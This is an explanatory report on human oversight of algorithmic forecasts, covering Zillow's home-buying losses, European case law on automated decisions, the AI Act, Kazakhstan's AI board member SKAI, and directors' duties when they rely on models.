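| Offers | Houses bought | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
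| $20,000 lower | 10 | +$140,000 |
| As first planned | 30 | −$60,000 |
| $20,000 higher | 68 | −$1,320,000 |

Raising the offers more than doubles purchases and multiplies the loss by 22, although the forecasts haven't changed. The company could make money by lowering its offers, but it would then buy only a third of the houses it planned to buy. A manager with a growth target would find that hard to choose.

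### What shareholders allege about the offers

Shareholders sued Zillow in 2021, claiming that it had misled them about how it priced houses. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes their allegations. Originally, a pricing expert adjusted Zillow's automated estimate of a house's current value, and other models then forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its price would change. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

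By then, the shareholders claim, Zillow was missing its purchase targets because it had underestimated how fast prices were rising. It responded with a programme called Project Ketchup, so named because the company had to catch up with its rivals. Between about June and August 2021, managers allegedly raised offers across all markets by an average of 4–8% above the prices suggested by the algorithm and the pricing analysts. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before these "overlays" and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after them.

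If the allegations are true, Zillow stopped pricing experts from changing initial offers because of something about a particular house, and added overlays that raised offers everywhere. The overlays contained no information about which houses were worth more, so they are a poor example of the human judgement that is supposed to correct a model.

Zillow gave a different account on most of these points:

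| | Shareholders' allegation | Zillow's account |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in purchases | The overlays caused it | Better pricing models and strong demand from sellers caused it |
| Nature of the overlays | Managers were overruling the algorithm | Overlays were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models |
| Disclosure | Zillow hid the overlays from investors | It told them it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market" |
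| Renovation backlog | Contractors refused work after Zillow cut their pay and the scope of jobs | Labour and materials were in short supply |

Former employees said the programme was discussed openly inside the company. One recalled managers announcing the increases at a monthly forecasting meeting in May or June 2021. Zillow allegedly gave staff T-shirts and water bottles shaped like ketchup bottles. At a company meeting that July or August, an employee asked the chief executive, Rich Barton, about the backlog, and he replied that Zillow might slow or stop purchases to clear it. If that recollection is right, the company had considered this step two or three months before it paused buying. The orders concern what executives told investors, so they do not show what Zillow's directors knew.

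### What the courts decided

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In December 2022, the US District Court let most of the case proceed, but at that stage a judge has to assume that the factual claims in a complaint are true. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the same court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group. It found that Zillow had not shown that its statements had no effect on its share price, a much narrower question than whether Zillow committed fraud.

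An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. On 28 October, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, according to Stempel's *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (2026). Insurance will cover about $48 million of it. The settlement still needs a judge's approval, and if it is approved, the former employees' accounts will not be tested at trial.

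According to the 2024 order, Zillow had disclosed overpaying by 5–7% on average, about the same percentage as the overlays. The match suggests a link, but the figures may not be directly comparable. On the earnings call, Zillow gave 5–7% as its expected loss per house after costs, which depends on renovation bills and market conditions as well as the offer. The two orders also describe the overlays slightly differently, as averaging 4–8% in the first and as increases of up to 7% in the second.

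### Bad forecasts or too much risk

Zillow said that prices had been harder to forecast than it had thought possible. Barton told investors that the errors had gone in both directions and made the company look more like a "leveraged housing trader" than the market maker it had set out to be. According to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*, Zillow's lawyers later argued that the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that simply did not work out.

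Another explanation is that the forecasts were ordinary and management bet too much on them. A 6% loss on the $491 million of houses that Zillow held at the end of 2020 would have been about $29 million, while the same percentage loss on $3.76 billion of houses is about $225 million. Borrowing adds to the risk. If a company buys a $400,000 house with $300,000 of debt, a 6% loss of $24,000 takes almost a quarter of the $100,000 it put in.

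The overlays can account for part of the change in results, but how much depends on the starting point. The change from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 6%, the middle of Zillow's range, is nearly 12 percentage points. Overlays of 4–8% would explain between a third and two thirds of that. If the starting point is instead the break-even result Zillow was aiming for, they could explain most or all of the expected loss.

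Zillow may also have had an innocent reason to raise its offers after the second quarter. It had made far more per house than it intended, which suggested that its offers were too low, and it told investors that it expected to return to its target range in the second half of the year. But houses bought at the higher offers would break even only if prices kept rising faster than the model predicted. The overlays were therefore a second forecast, about the whole market, and an error in it would affect every house.

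In a report at the time, Bank of America analysts examined more than 300 houses that Zillow had put up for sale. They concluded that it had greatly overpaid in some cities, leaving it exposed to even a mild cooling of the market (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). The sample probably overstates how much Zillow overpaid, because overpriced houses take longer to sell and so are more likely to be on the market on any given day.

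Opendoor, an older and larger rival, kept buying houses through the autumn of 2021 without a write-down on Zillow's scale, so the market alone can't explain Zillow's losses. But Opendoor also had large losses when the housing market weakened in 2022. That supports Barton's view that the business was inherently risky, although it doesn't excuse how Zillow priced its offers in the summer of 2021. The companies also differed in experience and in where they bought, so comparing them can't show how much of Zillow's losses came from bad forecasts and how much from bad management.

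The most plausible account combines these explanations. Zillow's forecasts had errors that a small business could have survived, but the company multiplied its purchases while those errors were changing direction. If the shareholders are right about the overlays, Zillow also deliberately made the errors worse to meet a target.

### What the directors could have asked for

A board overseeing such a business could first ask for the forecast errors on the houses the company bought. In the example, the average error is zero across all offers but $12,000 on the houses it bought, so a report on the model's general accuracy would not show the problem.

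The report should also group houses by month of purchase and include unsold ones. Zillow's published return per house covered only houses sold during the quarter. Good purchases tend to sell first, so that figure can look good while the number of unsold bad purchases grows. For unsold houses, the board would need valuations from someone independent of the pricing team, such as local estate agents, because the company's own model might repeat the original error.

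Directors could also ask how often staff changed the model's price, and in which direction. If staff raise 15% of offers and lower 12%, they are probably responding to individual houses. If they raise nearly all of them, someone has changed the company's pricing policy, and the board should hear the reason. The direction matters more than the number of changes, because managers with a growth target have a reason to raise offers but not to lower them.

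Finally, the board could set a loss at which purchases stop. Zillow's 2% range was only a target, and going outside it did not automatically stop purchases. Its second-quarter profit was almost three times the upper limit. This helped earnings but was also a warning that the forecasts might be unreliable, and the company went on to buy more houses.

A stop rule could pause new offers in a city when the last 50 houses bought there are worth, on average, at least 2% less than break-even. Suppose results on individual houses are independent and have a standard deviation of 8%. The average of 50 would then have a standard deviation of 8 / √50 = 1.1%. The rule would pause offers by mistake about 4% of the time if the company were really breaking even, and would almost always pause them if it were losing 6% a house. Results would not be independent in a market-wide shock, but a pause would also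 be most valuable then.

The rule has to take effect early because a company can't cancel all its commitments at once. Zillow bought about 745 houses a week in the third quarter. At an average loss of $31,600 per house, stopping four weeks earlier would have saved roughly $94 million. People with a purchase target to meet should not decide when to resume buying.

A board that buys companies faces the same selection problem. Sellers are more likely to accept a bid based on an overly optimistic forecast, and in an auction the most optimistic bidder tends to win. The board would also need to compare forecasts with results on its own completed deals, because testing a model on other companies' deals would not reveal how much this selection costs. If its forecasts were consistently too high, it would need to lower its bids.

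## European law on when a human has really decided

A company that buys houses can largely choose whether a person checks its model's prices, but European law gives organisations less choice over decisions about individuals, such as loan applicants and job seekers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Many organisations therefore have a member of staff make the final decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the restriction can still apply to the forecast in such cases.

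### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that forecast how likely people are to repay. It bases each score on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the inputs and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

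The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), sets out three conditions for the article to apply:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone).
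- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her to a similar degree.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

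Software had produced OQ's score, so the second condition was easy to meet. The harder question was whether a probability could be a decision when a lender still had to act on it. The CJEU read "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to deal with someone.

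A narrower reading would have left OQ without an explanation from anybody. Only the lender would have made a decision, so SCHUFA would have had no special duty to explain its score. Lenders generally cannot explain the score either, because they do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each refusal. If the employee refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score effectively determines the outcome. The judgment is about the agency, but a legal commentary on Mondaq argues that a bank relying this heavily on a score is also making automated decisions. According to the commentary, human involvement changes that only if it rests on real reflection.

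The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU took its account of that use from the Wiesbaden court. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and a high rate of agreement does not prove reliance. If a bank's staff refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same view.

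The bank could find out by giving staff a random sample of these files with the score removed. If they still refuse about 90 of every 100 files, the score changes few decisions. If they refuse only 60, the score causes about 35 refusals per 100 files.

Article 22 protects individuals, so it could apply to a management committee that dismisses the employees a performance model ranks lowest, but it does not apply to a forecast of whether an acquisition will succeed.

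### What claimants must prove

German courts have since disagreed about who must prove that a score was decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews their judgments:

| Court | What it accepted as proof |
|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that scores determine lenders' decisions |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | The commercial use of the score and letters from banks (€1,000 in damages) |
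| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | A presumption that the score was decisive, which SCHUFA failed to rebut (€3,000 in damages for several violations) |
| Higher Regional Courts in Munich and Nuremberg, February and June 2025 | Only specific evidence that the score determined the decision about the claimant |

SCHUFA said it would appeal against the three regional court judgments. The higher courts' approach is closer to the facts of each case, since German law requires lenders to consider matters such as income and assets. But under that approach applicants have to prove how a lender used the score, which usually only the lender knows.

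Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) also requires a specific decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and its system could automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice if a score was bad. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring, and a lower court upheld the order because the agency's customers, such as this company, relied on the score. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in June 2026 because the possibility of an automated decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had made one about the man.

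Germany's highest civil court may rule similarly. Ad Hoc News (2026) reported that the judges at a June 2026 hearing seemed likely to overturn a ruling that gave people broad rights to information from SCHUFA. They scheduled their decision for 21 October 2026.

### Advisers with the last word

A reviewer's formal authority can matter a great deal, as an Austrian dispute about job seekers shows. The public employment service, AMS, developed a system that forecasts people's prospects on the labour market. AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. The data protection authority objected that these guidelines did not bind AMS, that nobody could check compliance with them, and that some decisions might rest on the forecast alone (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

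The court overturned an earlier judgment in AMS's favour and asked for a new review. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the lower court again found the system compatible with the GDPR, noting that advisers kept full authority to decide. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, lists safeguards for the system: a compulsory interview with the job seeker, training to avoid bias, an ombuds office, and use of the forecast as a second opinion.

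The interview is probably the most useful of these for catching errors, because the adviser may hear something that is missing from the model's data, such as a job offer or a recent recovery from illness. Formal authority allows the adviser to correct an error, but an adviser with 15 minutes for each client and a target for closing cases might rarely use it.

### The explanation owed to the person scored

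People can't contest a forecast effectively without knowing what it was based on. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although its assessment had led to the refusal.

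An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already done enough. A second court appointed an expert, who said the woman needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and other people's scores for comparison.

The CJEU instead ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the woman to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one.

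If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a general rule that denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found the rule incompatible with the GDPR.

The Wiesbaden court applied this standard when OQ's case returned to it in late 2025. According to a summary from IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court found SCHUFA's explanation too general and ordered the Hesse commissioner, to whom OQ had first complained in 2018, to act. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that her score was 85.96%. That number looks reassuring, so on its own it would not have helped OQ see why a lender had refused her.

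### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

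The member states' governments seemed less keen on the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the amendments to Article 22. By June 2026, the AI part of the package had moved well ahead of the data part, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

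Germany may instead use the exception for decisions authorised by law. The CJEU noted that the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether current German rules on scoring qualify. PayTechLaw describes a proposed section of the federal data protection act that would give credit scoring a specific legal basis. If that section satisfies EU law, scoring could be lawful even when lenders rely strongly on the scores, although people would still have a right to human intervention.

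### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 22 mostly matters when no human has really decided. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead tells developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
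- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that bought a well-designed scoring system but punished staff for overriding it would therefore have difficulty complying.

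The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, select job applicants, help decide promotions or dismissals, or determine access to education and public benefits. It also covers some uses in policing, migration and the courts. The list does not include forecasts of acquisitions, house prices or trading losses. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a minor task, such as preparing files, but not if it profiles people. As in the SCHUFA judgment, a developer can't avoid the rules by describing profiling as preparation for someone else's decision.

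These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Steptoe, *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*). Six days earlier, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

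Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, warn that such rules could make oversight performative, with documents replacing judgement. An organisation could train its staff on automation bias, install an override button and record every review, and its reviewers could still approve whatever the system recommends. Article 14 makes oversight possible but does not specify how many errors overseers should catch.

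### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

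An employee who refused every low-scoring applicant without looking further would probably fail this test, as she would the EU's. In the EU, the decision would be unlawful unless an exception applied, but in the UK the bank could generally keep deciding this way, provided it told applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

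The UK test also focuses on whoever makes the decision, so it is less clear that a credit agency's score would count as a decision in itself. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. The UK therefore relies more on people contesting decisions afterwards, so the quality of the explanation and the appeal is especially important.

### The case against relying on human review

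All these laws assume that a person who really examines a forecast will improve the decision. Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. He argues that people are generally poor at overseeing algorithms, because they follow wrong outputs and override right ones. A legal requirement for oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the developer blame errors on the staff member who approved them.

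An online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), gives this argument some support. Its 292 participants chose to take recommendations for a prediction task from either an algorithm or another person. Participants who could adjust the recommendations were more willing to choose the algorithm. But the human monitors intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations. Lee and colleagues cite this result in their admissions paper as a reason to doubt human oversight.

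However, the participants were not professional reviewers, and professionals often have information the algorithm lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to help them support students. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions seemed to draw on information from outside the algorithm. Allegheny County's screeners could also check a faulty score against a family's records, and physicians were better at rejecting wrong advice when they had made their own diagnosis first.

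These examples suggest that review can work when people have independent information, relevant experience, enough time and real authority to disagree, but they do not show that it usually works. Lee and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other aims. A reviewer can therefore make better predictions and still depart from the policy she is supposed to apply.

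Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, with public review before the system is adopted. He does not propose removing people from decisions. The evidence requirement answers the objection that human review sometimes succeeds, because an agency with good reviewers should be able to show that their review works.

### Evidence of a real review

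Some evidence is easy to collect, but each kind can mislead on its own:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Whether the reviewer could have read the file | A slow reviewer may still follow the score |
| Information beyond the score | Whether she could have noticed an error | The file may contain the same wrong data as the model |
| Authority to change the result | Whether she could have acted on her doubts | She may never use it |
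| Override rate | Whether she ever disagrees | It does not show whether she was right |
| Successful appeals | Errors that reviewers missed | Most people with a good case may never appeal |

The time a reviewer spends on each file is the simplest thing to check. A bank reviewer who handles 300 files in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a loan application. If system records show that she opens only the page with the score, the bank would struggle to argue that she considered anything else. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to document how much weight they give the score compared with other criteria.

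Override rates are harder to interpret. A bank could test its reviewers by mixing closed cases into their work, half of them with deliberately false scores. Suppose two teams take this test, and 50 of every 1,000 scores in their real work are wrong. The table assumes that they perform equally well on real cases and that rejecting a correct score always leads to a wrong decision.

| | Team A | Team B |
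|---|---|---|
| False scores rejected in the test | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct scores rejected in the test | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Expected overrides in 1,000 real cases | 49 | 43 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 5 |
| Errors introduced | 19 | 38 |
| Errors remaining | 39 | 83 |

The teams override the score about equally often, but Team A reduces errors from 50 to 39, while Team B increases them to 83. A regulator that saw only the override rates would think both teams were reviewing the scores properly. A real test would need many more correct scores, because one or two rejections out of 50 are too few to measure a rate reliably.

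Staff can also shift their discretion to steps that the log does not record. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where staff resisted algorithmic tools and exercised their discretion in less visible ways. A loan officer who is not allowed to override a score, for example, might enter different income figures for an applicant until the score improves. A bank should therefore record changes to the inputs as well as to the result.

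An appeal brings in someone with a strong reason to find the error. To appeal, that person has to know that a forecast influenced the decision, understand which facts mattered, and reach someone who can change the result. The reviewer should not be the person who approved the first decision, and should see the applicant's new evidence before seeing the score. The Austrian mail-order case shows how an appeal can fail at the first step, because a customer who sees only that payment by invoice is unavailable may not know that a decision about him has been made.

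Appeals are a poor measure of how many errors a system makes. If a bank refuses 2,000 people, 40 appeal and 20 succeed, it cannot conclude that half of all its refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It may also have wrongly refused some of the 1,960 people who did not appeal. It could estimate how many by having an independent reviewer examine 100 of those refusals, chosen at random. If 10 were wrong, the bank would have about 196 more refusals to correct.

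## Kazakhstan's AI board member and the duties of directors

Under the European rules, a person should be able to correct software that helps make decisions about individuals. In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government instead made an AI system a decision-maker by electing it to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund holds the state's stakes in oil and gas, mining, energy and railway companies. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) puts its assets at $96 billion.

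### A language model with a vote

The system is called SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, and runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented it on 2 October as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called this a "quantum leap" in which technology and people start to make decisions together. SKAI votes alongside human directors on real business, whereas the AI board in the INSEAD experiment was simulated.

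SKAI analyses the fund's internal rules, outside regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's press release *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the fund uploaded all the board's documents from those years and trained the system on them. "Trained" could mean that engineers adjusted the language model to fit past decisions, which would teach it the board's habits. It could also mean that they let the model search an archive, which would mainly give it precedents to cite.

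At a government briefing in January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI produces an opinion on each of the three to seven items at a meeting and bases its vote on that opinion. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, he said that SKAI had taken part in six meetings and, like the other members, had voted in favour of practically every item.

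At its first meeting, in October, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% from a year earlier, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would far exceed its purchasing plan for the year. The press release lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 with 516 producers in the same months of 2024.

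The 2024 figures look wrong, because a buyer would normally have at least one contract with each supplier. They also imply that the average contract shrank from about 1 billion tenge to 100 million. The press release may contain a typing error, but a director who noticed the discrepancy would have had good reason to ask where SKAI's figures came from.

SKAI's independence is doubtful too. The government is the fund's only shareholder, the prime minister chairs its board, and a government ministry owns the language model. SKAI runs on the computers of Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. Montagnani and Passador argue that directors should disclose any material influence they have over the AI systems that support a board's decisions. By that standard, the prime minister should disclose his government's ownership of the model.

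### Why the votes reveal so little

SKAI may have agreed with the other members because it had learned from 17 years of the board's decisions. A system trained this way will tend to approve the kind of proposal the board approves. The two admissions models matched new decisions fairly well because they too had learned from the same office's earlier decisions.

SKAI could also have influenced the members, if they read its opinions before forming their own. Or the items may have been uncontroversial. In 2025, the board's business included approving its own work plan and the annual report, and committees examined many matters before they reached the board. Management would probably also withdraw or rework a proposal that it expected the board to reject.

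A run of approvals is weak evidence that SKAI can tell good proposals from bad ones. In its annual report, Samruk-Kazyna (2026) counts 79 items at 21 board meetings in 2025, or about four per meeting, so SKAI probably voted on about 24 items at its six meetings. If 2% of the proposals that reach the board are bad, the chance that none of the 24 was bad is 0.98²⁴ ≈ 62%. In that case, a voter that rejects every bad proposal and no good ones would approve all 24, and so would a program that approves everything.

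An unbroken run of approvals is therefore only 1.6 times as likely from the program as from the perfect critic, so it should barely change anyone's view of which one the fund has. Any votes SKAI did not cast in favour would be more informative, but BAQ.KZ gives no details of them.

SKAI's vote had almost no chance of changing a decision, so any influence it had must have come from its opinions. The board decides by simple majority. If all eight members vote, SKAI can change the result only when the other seven split 4–3.

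The fund could test how much SKAI's opinions influence members by showing them the opinion before the discussion for a randomly chosen half of the items, and afterwards for the rest. If members question proposals less often after reading a favourable opinion, they are probably deferring to it. With about 80 items a year, this test could take several years to detect a small effect.

Testing SKAI itself would be quicker. Staff could add a serious fault to old proposals, such as a missing valuation or a saving counted twice, and submit them to SKAI. If it approved those too, its past approvals would be very weak evidence that the proposals were sound.

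### The rule that directors must be people

In January 2026, an association of Kazakhstan's minority shareholders published a reply from the country's financial regulator. The regulator cited Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, under which only a natural person (a human being) can be a director. It said the rule was mandatory for all such companies, whoever owns them. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal responsibility, and that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

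The fund had defended the appointment by citing a separate law on the fund, under which its board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. But the law firm Unicase points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that this provision determines who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The general company law applies wherever the separate law has no rule of its own.

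If the appointment is unlawful, a director or shareholder could challenge the board's decisions in court. Kazakh law allows a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision to challenge it if the board broke the required procedure. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder or the company.

Unicase identifies two weak points in the procedure. The first is that directors may not delegate their role, but people have to upload SKAI's documents and set it up for meetings. The second is that members can vote by absentee ballot without meeting, and the result is valid only if enough of them return their ballots in time. It is unclear who would sign SKAI's ballot or whether it would count.

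This problem has almost certainly arisen already. In 2025 the board held only five of its 21 meetings in person, and SKAI took part in six, so at least one of those six must have been an absentee vote. Somebody presumably submitted SKAI's ballot for it.

A successful challenge still seems unlikely. The only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI, and directors who voted for a decision cannot challenge it under this rule. One human member, elected in December 2025, missed all three of his meetings that year, so he might have had the right to sue, but he had no obvious reason to. Unicase nevertheless advises investors who deal with the fund to consider asking for a written promise of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision because SKAI took part. The board's powers include setting the terms of large bond issues, so even a small risk could matter to those investors.

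The official descriptions of SKAI have become more cautious. In September 2025, the fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. In June 2026, the fund's railway subsidiary filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong. Its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis", separate from the four independent directors. The *Board of Directors* section of the fund's 2025 sustainability report also calls only those four people independent, but it still counts SKAI among the board's eight members. The regulator objected that the rule applies to every company, and calling the appointment a pilot does not resolve that objection.

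The fund could keep the system's analysis and avoid the legal problem by removing SKAI's vote. International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer instead of a director. Aiden Insight follows discussions and offers analysis and recommendations.

Birchall reported in November 2026 that SKAI was still on the board. On 1 December, Zhenis Kassymbek became the fund's chief executive, and President Tokayev criticised its boards of directors as ineffective and called for a package of reforms within a month. Kemelova's report of these events does not mention SKAI. The government elects the directors, so the change of chief executive does not by itself affect SKAI's seat. It is unclear whether the reforms will affect it.

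Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes a plan to extend the fund's AI assistants to the companies it owns. Within two years, the fund wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions. A person will still be answerable for most of those decisions and for nearly all board decisions elsewhere, so the more common legal question is what human directors must do when they rely on a forecast.

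### Relying on officers, experts and software

Under the business judgement rule, courts do not second-guess directors' decisions, even those that turn out badly, if the directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Langenbucher explains that directors must critically review the material information but do not have to work through everything available.

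The best-known case on inadequate information is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. At a two-hour meeting, the directors of Trans Union, which leased railway wagons, had approved the company's sale for $55 a share. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement. The price was far above the market price of about $38, but the court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves.

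The $55 price was based partly on a calculation by Trans Union's finance chief, who had tested whether the company's cash flow could pay for a buyout at $50 and at $60 a share. This showed what a buyer could afford to borrow, not what the company was worth. Van Gorkom did not explain how he had arrived at $55, and the directors did not ask. A board makes the same mistake if it accepts a forecast without asking what the model estimates.

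Delaware changed its law in 1986 to let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The protection does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, and shareholders can still ask a court to stop a deal.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law gives further protection to directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to information from anyone else if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care. The court in *Van Gorkom* added that reliance must not be blind.

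No court appears to have decided how section 141(e) applies to AI. Software is not an officer or an employee, and it is not a person in the ordinary legal sense, so the protection probably depends on who presents the forecast:

| How the forecast reaches the directors | Likely position under section 141(e) |
|---|---|
| The finance chief presents it and explains its limits | Covered, because directors are relying on an officer's report |
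| An outside adviser runs the model | Covered, if the company chose the adviser carefully and forecasting is within the adviser's competence |
| It appears in a management paper that does not mention a model | Probably covered, unless something should have made the directors suspicious |
| A director asks a chatbot herself | Probably not covered, because no person presented the information |
| An AI system with a board seat supplies it | Probably not covered, unless an officer adopts it as part of a report |

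The business judgement rule can still protect a director who lacks this protection from liability if she informed herself adequately, and a chatbot's answer might be one of several sources she considered. But she has more to explain than a colleague who relied on the finance chief's report, even if both saw the same number.

Some legal scholars think a board abdicates its authority by using a model that nobody can explain. Langenbucher disagrees because she thinks they focus on one element of the decision and overlook the board's broader judgement. She also thinks a board is unlikely, for now, to rely on AI so completely that it abdicates. In her view, directors may ask a language model well-defined questions if they have a basic understanding of what it can and cannot do.

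Her position makes most sense for forecasts with a measured record, such as the manufacturer's copper-price forecasts, because directors can check the record instead of an explanation. Most forecasts about acquisitions have no such record, so an explanation matters more for them.

### Informing judgement or replacing it

According to Montagnani and Passador, courts defer to directors because directors usually know more about the business than a judge does and make their own decisions, even the bad ones. If an opaque system effectively makes the decision, this reason for deference no longer holds. Montagnani and Passador conclude that courts should defer only where algorithmic tools inform the directors' judgement and do not replace it. Otherwise, they argue, the business judgement rule would protect directors who abdicate their responsibility.

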